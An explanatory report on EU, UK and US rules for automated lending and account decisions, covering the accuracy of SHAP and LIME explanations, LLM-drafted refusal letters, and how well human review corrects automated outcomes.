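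In the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), the recital now begins with the person's right not to be subject to an automated decision, but still says that a company may automate a decision that a human could have taken. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, reports no further change to the article or the recital. This compromise fits Truth on the Market's complaint that the Council trims the law and puts more into recitals. The recital would give banks a helpful argument but not the certainty they wanted, because a recital cannot override an article, and a court could still hold that a lender with capable loan officers does not need to automate.

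The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which represent the data protection authorities at EU level, adopted a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. The opinion is best known for opposing a narrower definition of personal data. The Council presidency says it considered the opinion further before writing the April text.

A less noticed amendment could also affect people who want an explanation. The Commission would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A bank might use this against a customer who asks for the logic behind an account closure in order to sue. The Council's May text instead requires the company to demonstrate that the person has an abusive intention, for instance because they offered to withdraw the request in return for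 some benefit. In June, the presidency warned that lowering companies' burden of proof would impair people's rights, but it still asked the member states for their views on wording that would lower it.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) summarizes the GDPR changes without mentioning automated decisions, which suggests that the Council made no major new change to Article 22 after June. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). German officials had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the package first. The presidency acknowledged in June that the lack of such an assessment had made the negotiations harder. Without one, legislators have little evidence of how many more loan or account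 decisions companies would automate.

Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, and a bank that relies on the proposed wording is taking a legal risk.

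### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU, has gone further than the Commission proposes. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in February 2026. EDRi's phrase about a permission with conditions fits this law better than the Commission's draft.

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.
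- Article 22B keeps strict limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data.
- Article 22C requires companies to tell people about significant automated decisions and to let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

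A British lender that uses no sensitive data therefore no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for processing the data. A bank whose transformer processes whole account histories would have to remove payments that reveal sensitive data or be ready to argue that its decision was not based on them.

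People in the UK keep the right to contest a decision, but the law is less clear about how much they must be told first. Article 22C requires "information about" the decision, and the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet* does not bind British courts. The UK has, however, tightened its rules on closing payment accounts. Since April 2026, a provider that closes an account opened after that date must generally give 90 days' notice and a sufficiently specific explanation, with exceptions for suspected crime.

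The new law also creates a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing and detecting crime, for which a firm can process data without weighing its interests against the individual's. But Article 22B forbids solely automated significant decisions that rely on this legal basis, a restriction that payment firms could easily overlook. A bank that wants its fraud model to close accounts without human involvement has to use another basis. If it chooses ordinary legitimate interests, it must weigh the benefit of stopping fraud against the harm to customers whom the model wrongly flags.

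## Whether explanations of deep-learning models are accurate

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU required companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied". Supporters of post-hoc explanations think a lender can do this without examining the network's internal workings, while Rudin argued that any simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere. Recent experiments suggest that good tools find inputs that mattered to a refusal. But the few reasons that fit in a letter can change depending on the random sample used or the customer the lender picks for comparison.

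### Faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves for the person concerned. It is stable if it stays much the same when someone repeats the calculation or changes a detail that should not matter. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, if a lender gave low income as the reason in every rejection letter, its explanation would be stable but often wrong.

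Researchers usually measure faithfulness by altering a person's data and recording how the model's output changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three such measures:

- Sufficiency keeps only the named inputs and tests whether the model still gives nearly the same result.
- Comprehensiveness removes the named inputs and tests how far the result changes.
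- Infidelity makes many changes to the data and tests how well the explanation's figures predict the changes in the output.

There is a proof that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a network estimates a default risk of 5% for a typical approved customer. Either a court judgment for debt or an insolvency record raises the estimate to 40%, and having both does not raise it further. High card use adds 5 percentage points, so an applicant with all three gets an estimate of 45%.

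| Reason named | Estimate with only this factor (sufficiency) | Estimate without this factor (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | 40% | 45% |
| High card use | 10% | 40% |

The court judgment scores higher on sufficiency because it produces most of the risk on its own, but card use scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing the judgment changes nothing while the insolvency record remains. A bank that reports a high faithfulness score therefore has to say which measure it used and why that measure suits a refusal letter.

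### Running the same tool twice

To calculate Shapley values for a network, the usual software fills in "absent" inputs with values from a sample of other customers, often 100. A different sample gives slightly different Shapley values. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the software five times on the same model and person, using a different sample each time. One of their models was a transformer adapted to tables of data.

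With that transformer and Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, the leading input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A newer sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, the usual leading input ranked first in about 96% of runs. Hwang and colleagues open with a German Credit applicant whose two explanations had none of their top three reasons in common, but such complete disagreement must be unusual on that dataset.

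The 42.9% figure covers all 9,000 people in the test set, not only those a lender would refuse, and the test ranked inputs by size even if they counted in the person's favour. The inputs' shares barely moved, but their order changed because several shares were nearly equal. A notice that listed all of these inputs might therefore have stayed the same, but one with only one or two reasons would often have differed, even when the model was confident of its prediction.

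Replacing the random sample with a few typical customer profiles makes the results much more repeatable. On the same dataset, however, in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model, the three leading inputs calculated with these profiles differed substantially from those calculated with the full training data.

The 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so a lender could repeat the calculation several times for everyone it refuses. A payment firm could not do this within a 250-millisecond decision, but it could do so later for customers who ask.

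Other methods are not clearly better. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, while rankings from DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactuals, were close to random. Unstable rankings matter less for counterfactuals, since several different ones can all be true. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), both LIME and SHAP scored low enough to count as highly unstable on a neural network trained on credit data. DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers, was more stable.

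### Choosing the reference customer

A lender can avoid random samples by comparing every applicant with one fixed customer. The choice of reference still matters, as it did in the earlier example of card use and a recent move, and it matters even between two approved customers with the same estimated risk. Suppose a simple model estimates the risk of default, in per cent, as

risk = 2 + 10u + 3k + 5uk

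where u is the share of the card limit in use and k is the number of missed payments. An applicant who uses 80% of the limit and has missed two payments gets 24%. Customer A uses 60% and has missed none. Customer B uses 20% and has missed one. The model gives both customers 8%, and the lender approved both.

| | Compared with customer A | Compared with customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own estimate | 8% | 8% |
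| After changing only card use to the applicant's | 10% | 17% |
| After changing only missed payments to the applicant's | 20% | 12% |
| After changing both | 24% | 24% |
| Shapley share of card use | (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 points | (9 + 12) / 2 = 10.5 points |
| Shapley share of missed payments | (12 + 14) / 2 = 13 points | (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5 points |

Neither calculation contains a mistake, but the main reason for refusal is missed payments in one and card use in the other. Because Shapley values always add up to the correct total, a correct total is not evidence that the lender has named the right reason.

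The same reversal can happen with more realistic data. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and scored them with boosted trees. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of their available credit. The delinquency contributed most to the refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad group of people who had narrowly passed, but credit use contributed most when the applicant was compared with people who had passed despite similar payment histories.

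Shanklin and colleagues argue that US law favours a reference close to the approval line, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. They examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank that later applied for a patent on it. The procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrated it with a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input. A reference near the line is sensible, but it does not determine the order of the reasons, since customers A and B are equally far from the line. A lender should at least choose its reference before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could pick the reference that gives the reason it finds least awkward.

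### When inputs overlap

Credit files contain many inputs that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose an applicant owes €4,500 on a card with a €5,000 limit, so card use is 90%. To find the effect of card use alone, explanation software may reset it to 20% but leave the balance and limit unchanged. That combination is impossible, and the network's training data contained nothing like it, so the estimate may be meaningless. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and card use as one block.

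Overlap between fields can also push an important reason down the list. If a missed payment appears in two fields and accounts for 12 points of risk, each field may get 6 points. A separate factor that adds 8 points then comes first.

Some methods keep the altered records realistic by filling in absent inputs only with values found among similar customers. However, these methods can attribute part of a decision to an input the network ignores, because that input is correlated with one the network uses. This is risky for a US lender because the official commentary on Regulation B limits the reasons a lender may give to factors it actually scored.

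Even an exact calculation on separate inputs can leave out the reason an applicant most needs. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally between credit history and card use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, but the notice gives an applicant whose card figure is wrong no reason to check it.

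### A test on 3,000 refused applicants

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested explanation tools on US credit bureau data. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools in consumer lending. The test of refusal reasons covered tools from five companies and four open-source tools. Each tool had to identify the four inputs that best accounted for the refusal of each of 3,000 applicants with an estimated default risk above 10%.

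Nobody knows the true reasons for a network's decision, so the researchers used two indirect tests. They looked for real applicants who closely resembled the refused person on the four named inputs. If the model approved many of these people, other inputs must have mattered. The researchers also changed the four inputs, in a favourable direction where possible, and measured how far the estimated risk fell. These are the average results for the complex models, which included boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of inputs:

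| How the tool chose the four inputs | Similar applicants whom the model approved | Change in estimated risk | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions to risk | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

SHAP identified relevant inputs far more reliably than chance, but LIME did only slightly better than chance. LIME did much better on a logistic regression, probably because it approximates the model with a weighted sum, and a logistic regression already contains one. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's approximation typically accounted for only about 54% of the variation in the original model's output near the case being explained.

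The accuracy of an explanation also depends on how the lender uses SHAP. Some tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so they could list an input that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With one of these tools, the model approved 24% of the similar applicants.

The study also shows how often tools disagree, a problem that Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues described in 2022. On the complex models, two tools that used SHAP's largest contributions shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, while two LIME tools shared 0.3. The published averages imply that a SHAP tool and a LIME tool shared about 0.35, or roughly one common reason for every three applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore send the same person letters with almost entirely different reasons.

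Some of this disagreement is harmless. If one tool names mortgage payments that were 30 days late and another names payments that were 60 days late, the letter would say "late mortgage payments" in both cases. When Blattner and Spiess grouped inputs by what they described, agreement between the better SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to 2.3 out of four reasons, so nearly two still differed.

The 2023 results support defenders of post-hoc explanations more than Rudin's critics might expect, but they do not establish that the tools named the principal reasons. The data provider had masked some input descriptions, so the researchers could not test the wording of actual notices. Changing the four best inputs reversed only 13% of refusals. In a model with hundreds of inputs, four reasons may all be relevant and still account for little of the decision.

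### Models built to mislead

A dishonest lender could also design its model to deceive the explanation tool. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP query the model with altered records, many of which don't resemble any real customer's. The lender can add a detector for such records and have the model decide real applications by gender, for example, but use a harmless input for any record it detects as altered. The tool then reports the harmless input as the reason for the model's decisions.

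Researchers are still developing defences. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one, and *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests a new explanation method against the same attack. In the *Rule of Thumb* test on German Credit data, the model predicts repayment from gender, and the decoy is a new input calculated from the other inputs.

Gabriel Laberge and colleagues showed in 2023 that a company can make a sensitive input look less important without tampering with the model, by carefully selecting the customers in SHAP's comparison sample. This may be a more realistic danger than tampering, because choosing a sample is a normal part of using SHAP.

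Supervisors can get around the detector by studying decisions on real applicants, as Blattner and Spiess did in their test with similar people. If the model refuses women but approves men with the same value for the supposed reason, that reason cannot explain the difference. Individual applicants have no access to such data and depend on an authority or a court to obtain it.

### Transaction histories and links between users

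All the lending tests above used tables of named inputs. Revolut's transformer can process 6,500 events for one account, and calculating exact Shapley values for individual events would involve a number of combinations nearly 2,000 digits long. Each event's share would also tend to be tiny and close to the others, which is when rankings are least stable.

A lender can make the calculation manageable by grouping the events, for example into salary, rent, gambling and cash withdrawals. Ten groups give only 1,024 combinations. But the lender decides what belongs in each group, and the network's output may not depend on those categories. It might depend on the timing of payments in every group.

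Removing a group also creates an unrealistic account. Without its salary payments, an account might show €2,000 of spending a month and no income, while its balance stays the same. The model's estimate for that account is weak evidence of how the salary affected the real customer's estimate.

Attention weights, which a transformer uses to mix events, do not necessarily explain its decision. Later layers mix and transform the results again, so a large weight on an event does not show that the decision would change without that event.

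For graph networks, the difficulty extends to other people's data, because removing the link between a customer and a shared device may also change the network's representations of everyone else connected to that device. Shanklin and colleagues cite research on graph networks which concluded that faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal" in some settings. That would be hard to accept when a firm closes a customer's account, because the law requires an explanation of the procedure actually used. More usefully, the same research recommends choosing the measure to suit the task. A payment firm could test whether the fraud flag disappears when it removes the link it plans to cite.

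A faithful explanation may still not be useful. The statement "A card payment of €40 on 3 March raised your estimated risk by 2 points" could be accurate, but the customer would not know what was wrong with the payment.

### Notices written by language models

Companies can use a language model to turn these figures into a readable letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes a typical prompt. It gives the language model the three largest SHAP values, the applicant's data, the estimated risk, the threshold and, where available, averages for accepted applicants. The language model then writes a text for that applicant.

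Any error in the SHAP values passes into the letter. The language model can add its own errors by using other information to give reasons that the credit model never used. If it learns that accepted applicants earn more on average, it may mention income even though income hardly affected the estimate. The language model's instructions can also include the applicant's protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin, which the credit model did not use. Two people refused for the same reason might then receive different explanations.

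Fluent writing makes such errors harder to notice. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) cites earlier work that separates plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a reader, from faithful ones. A language model is very good at writing plausible explanations, but it cannot write a faithful one if its instructions leave out the necessary facts. In the earlier example of high card use and a recent move, a language model given only the shares of 19 and 11 points could not infer that the lender would have accepted either factor alone.

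The lender's safest option is to set the reasons and figures first and let the language model choose only the wording. A simple program can then reject any letter that contains a different number or an extra reason. This ensures that the letter matches the explanation, but the explanation may still misrepresent how the network made its decision.

### Exact calculations, checks and agreement

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can argue that many of these problems come from poor implementation, which is convincing for random variation. Software can compute Shapley values exactly for boosted trees, and for deep networks with few inputs or blocks of inputs, since six blocks give only 64 combinations. With a fixed reference customer, the result is then the same every time. However, an exact calculation still depends on the reference and still divides joint effects by formula.

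Lenders can also check each notice before sending it by resetting the named inputs to approved values and running the model again to see whether the estimate falls below the limit. If it does not, the notice has left out something that would still have led to a refusal. Judging by the FinRegLab results, most notices with four single inputs would fail this test on a complex model. Grouping related inputs should help, because people who improve one usually improve the others.

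A bank has to test whether explanations of its own model are accurate, because a good result elsewhere is weak evidence about that model. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP failed a basic faithfulness test in 6% of cases on housing data and 26% on wine data.

Comparing explanation methods can help lenders spot inaccurate explanations. In Blattner and Spiess's study, the more faithful tools agreed more often, while the explanations from less faithful tools had almost nothing in common. A lender could send a case to an employee whenever two good tools produce different reasons. But agreement does not prove accuracy, since two tools that use the same unsuitable reference can make the same mistake.

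### How much error the law allows

Neither EU nor US law sets a percentage of explanations that must be accurate. The commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons and forbids them to omit any principal reason. Both rules apply to each notice, so a lender whose explanations are right in 96% of cases has no obvious defence in the other 4%.

Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors, meaning mechanical, electronic or clerical mistakes that a lender made despite reasonable procedures to prevent them. A software fault might qualify, but a lender would find it harder to excuse the known instability of an explanation method it chose and never tested.

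Some inaccuracies would not make a US notice unlawful. The lender does not have to say how much each factor counted, so two runs that list the same four reasons in a different order probably both comply. It is much riskier legally to name an input that the model did not use, or to omit one without which the lender would have approved the loan. In the EU, a lender that adds exact figures takes a further risk, because "card use added 19 points" can be wrong even when card use was a real reason.

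## Whether human review corrects automated decisions

A refused applicant usually cannot tell whether the lender's explanation is accurate, so it matters whether an employee will examine the case and overrule the model when it is wrong. EU and Californian law both rely heavily on such reviewers. But in experiments, people who review a model's advice often follow bad advice as readily as good, or override good advice because of their own prejudices. Review is more promising when staff check a limited number of doubtful cases and have information the model lacks.

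### What counts as human involvement

Under the European guidelines on Article 22, oversight of a decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must be competent and authorised to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority, explains what this means in practice. It gives the example of a manager who has formal authority to change an alert and can see that it concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change it in the system. The final guidance appeared in July 2025 and still requires reviewers to look beyond the model's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful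 human intervention*.

California's definition of human involvement, in § 7001(e) of the CPPA's regulations, asks somewhat less of the reviewer.

| | European guidelines and Dutch guidance | California, § 7001(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can make the decision and broadly understands how the model reaches its results | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | Considers all relevant data, including facts the model did not use | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
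| Authority | Can overrule the model, and does so when necessary | Can make or change the decision |
| Time | Has enough for the type of decision | No express requirement |

Critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that companies could satisfy this definition with minimal review. They pointed to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, and wanted the rule to require enough time and resources for the review. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its response to public comments, the agency says that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. It adds that the reviewer need not examine "all" information, and that a business cannot use self-certification to avoid the rules. These replies would help a consumer challenge a 20-second review, but they are weaker than a requirement in the regulation itself.

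Under the GDPR, whether a decision counts as automated also depends on how much the reviewer relied on the model. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Dutch parliament, the SCHUFA judgment means that a decision can count as automated even if a human takes the final step, provided that it depends mainly on a computed probability. California has no equivalent rule. If a reviewer there analyses every file and agrees with the model every time, the lender would probably fall outside the ADMT rules, whereas a European authority could treat the same record as evidence of token review.

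### Review before and after a decision

If an employee meaningfully reviews a case before the company decides, Article 22 does not apply. The company then needs no exception to the article's prohibition on solely automated decisions, and the person loses the rights that depend on the article. If an employee reviews the case only after a complaint, the decision is still solely automated, and the review is one of the safeguards the company must provide. California makes the same distinction. There, a review after the decision can at most exempt the company from offering an opt-out, under the human appeal exception.

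Companies therefore have a reason to add a human reviewer, even one with little to do. Borrowers would still have their rights under the Consumer Credit Directive, but that directive does not protect a customer whose bank closes their account after a fraud flag. If an employee spends half a minute on the file, that customer may get neither a proper review nor the right to contest the decision, unless an authority or court finds that the review was only a token one.

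A fraud flag that only sends a case to an investigator is usually acceptable. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch public bodies may select risky cases automatically, without a specific law, if they first address the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each case. The Dutch government understood this to mean that any consequences for the person flagged must wait until after that assessment. A bank that freezes an account immediately and investigates later does not meet this condition, because the customer loses access to the money before anyone assesses the case.

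### Uber's automatic suspensions

The largest fine so far for automated decisions concerned suspensions of this kind. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

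Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A fraud flag or low customer ratings led to temporary suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent suspension. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions in *Automated decisions* (2026). The effects were significant because drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

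Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. A review after a driver complains would not resolve the authority's objection, since the driver has already lost income by then. But the two sides contradict each other about permanent deactivations, and a court may have to settle that dispute.

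The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. No court had issued a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared on 8 October. The amount of the fine, about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, is far from certain. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis finding that courts have annulled, or companies are challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

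PPC Land also suggests that the Commission's proposed rewording of Article 22 might have helped Uber argue that automatic suspension was necessary for its contracts with drivers. Uber would still have had to inform the drivers and offer human intervention.

If the decision stands, the greatest risk for banks is in temporary measures. A short freeze on an account that receives someone's wages could be as serious as a driver's suspension. The case offers little guidance on how thorough a review must be, because the authority found that no review had taken place.

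### Courts on token review

Dutch courts considered how much human review is enough in an earlier case against Uber. Drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal sued after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree on a deactivation. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

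The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in 2023, holding that Uber had not shown the team's involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. A company therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers examined and how they could have reached a different conclusion, not just proof that two people approved the decision.

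Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a similar approach in December 2023 to a model that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. A lower court had considered it enough that advisers had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the lower court should have examined whether the model's result largely determined what the advisers did.

### When a reviewer does more harm than good

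Even a conscientious reviewer can make decisions worse. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 loan applicants, and 100 of the refusals are wrong because the applicant's true risk is within the lender's limit. Staff review all 1,000 refusals and reverse 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. They correct 40 mistakes but make 45 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 105.

In general, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

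ae > b(1 − e)

where e is the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and b the share of right decisions that the reviewer reverses. The better the model, the more careful a reviewer has to be before disagreeing with it. A simple count treats every mistake as equally bad, and a wrongly refused applicant may reasonably think that 40 corrections are worth 45 unwarranted approvals.

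### Experiments with bankers and fraud analysts

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), tested 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. The bankers chose which applicant to lend to in each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game in which they received money, tripled it, and decided how much to return. Each banker's pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned.

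Some bankers chose without advice, while others had advice from either a "fair" model that did not use sex or nationality or a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The advice came with a LIME explanation showing how each characteristic counted for or against the applicant. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, so their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced sex bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality and could override the fair model to favor them. An early summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission unit, reported that participants largely ignored the models' advice, which suggests that their own preferences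 were at least as much of a problem as uncritical trust in the model.

In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and an explanation do not stop discrimination, but weaker evidence about how often loan officers catch ordinary mistakes, because participants chose between two players of a game rather than deciding on one applicant with a full file.

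Other experiments show that reviewers miss errors and that a score can change how cautious they are. Walter (2023) cites a laboratory study by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect output. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked lay people to decide on government loans for home improvements. Participants who saw a risk score became more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A bank's staff could therefore refuse more people after it introduces a score, even if the score is accurate.

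Fraud analysts have taken part in two closely related experiments. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues gave three professional analysts real payments from an online retailer, with or without the model's score and an explanation of it. The analysts were more accurate with explanations, but the researchers had adjusted the sample so that half the payments were fraudulent, and they counted every mistake equally.

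In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. They used the true fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and gave the analysts 500 payments under each condition. The analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, so rejecting a genuine $1,000 order counted for more than rejecting a $20 one. They also tested random and irrelevant explanations to see whether the content of the explanations mattered.

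In the second experiment, the researchers found no evidence that SHAP, LIME or a third method improved the analysts' decisions. The change in the fraud rate alone makes the two results hard to compare, because an analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time at the true rate but only half the time in the adjusted sample. The second experiment had too few analysts to rule out a modest benefit, and the retailer's model was a collection of decision trees, not a deep network. Even so, the experiment gives a payment firm little reason to assume that showing its analysts explanations will reduce mistakes.

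Explanations can also make reviewers too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions, so the effect on loan officers could differ. Using a readable model may not solve the problem either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a problem for Rudin's argument that staff can correct a transparent model more easily.

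### Overrides and successful appeals in practice

Reviewers in real organisations seem to make both kinds of mistake. *Managers versus Machines* (2022), a study of commercial credit ratings, cites work by Carter and Hersh with a large bank, where most managers did not change their beliefs about loans after seeing a model's predictions. In Polish job centres, by contrast, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and staff changed the result in fewer than one case in a hundred.

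A low override rate can mean that the model is good or that nobody is really checking it. A higher rate can be misleading too. In the example of 1,000 refusals, staff reversed 85, or 8.5%. That rate looks like active oversight, but the reversals made the results slightly worse.

Successful complaints are equally hard to interpret. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has upheld roughly a third of complaints in recent years, so independent review often changes the outcome. But these complaints cover all kinds of financial products, and most are not about automated decisions. They also come from people who persisted after the company had rejected their complaint. If 20 of 1,000 refused applicants went to an ombudsman and 7 won, that would not show how many of the other 980 refusals were wrong.

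A bank can learn more by testing its reviewers. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having them decide some cases before they see the model's output and then comparing the results. It also suggests mixing random cases in with the flagged ones, so that reviewers cannot assume every file is suspicious. A bank could also insert cases whose correct outcome it already knows, which would let it estimate a and b directly.

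### How much time each case gets

Manual reviews added up quickly for the retailer in the fraud experiments. Its system automatically approved 82.1% of payments, rejected 3.2%, and sent the remaining 14.7%, which had intermediate scores, to analysts. If the study's eight-week dataset of 231,362 payments included all of the retailer's payments, it handled about 4,130 a day and analysts had to review about 607 of them. The retailer's own rules also sent some additional payments to analysts.

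Suppose an analyst has seven hours a day for reviewing cases. The number of analysts then determines the time for each payment:

| Analysts | Time per payment |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 2 minutes |
| 7 | about 5 minutes |
| 15 | about 10 minutes |

In two minutes, an analyst may notice that the billing and delivery addresses differ because the order is a birthday present, but does not have time to phone the customer. The retailer therefore lets analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, who can do more research or contact the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this second check as much more likely to reach the right decision, but far more expensive. If analysts escalated a tenth of the 607 payments and each review took 20 minutes, the retailer would need about three senior analysts.

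### Conditions under which review works

Defenders of human review can fairly object that in many experiments, the reviewers have no more information than the model and no way to get more. HIIG, a German research institute for internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

Some of the best field evidence that human reviewers can correct automated errors comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault caused the system to display some scores wrongly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had information from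 the caller and could consult the family's records, so they did not depend on the score alone.

A lender can give its reviewers a similar advantage by letting them ask for a missing payslip or call the applicant. It can also concentrate their time on doubtful cases. In the example of 1,000 refusals, suppose the 200 most uncertain include 60 of the 100 mistakes. If staff review only those 200 with the same skill as before, they correct 24 mistakes and make 7 new ones, so wrong decisions fall from 100 to 83. They also have five times as long for each case. If the extra time let them catch 70% of the mistakes in this group, wrong decisions would fall to 65.

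Sending uncertain predictions to human reviewers only works if the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well and reviewers use their discretion fairly. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines a design that marks uncertain predictions with a yellow flag so that the lender looks at them again. A loan officer may then approve someone whom the model underrated because it had little data on similar people. But the officer may also refuse someone whom the model would have approved. If such refusals fall mainly on a protected group, its members are worse off than with the model alone. A lender can avoid this by reviewing only the model's refusals, but reviewers then can't catch loans that the lender should not make.

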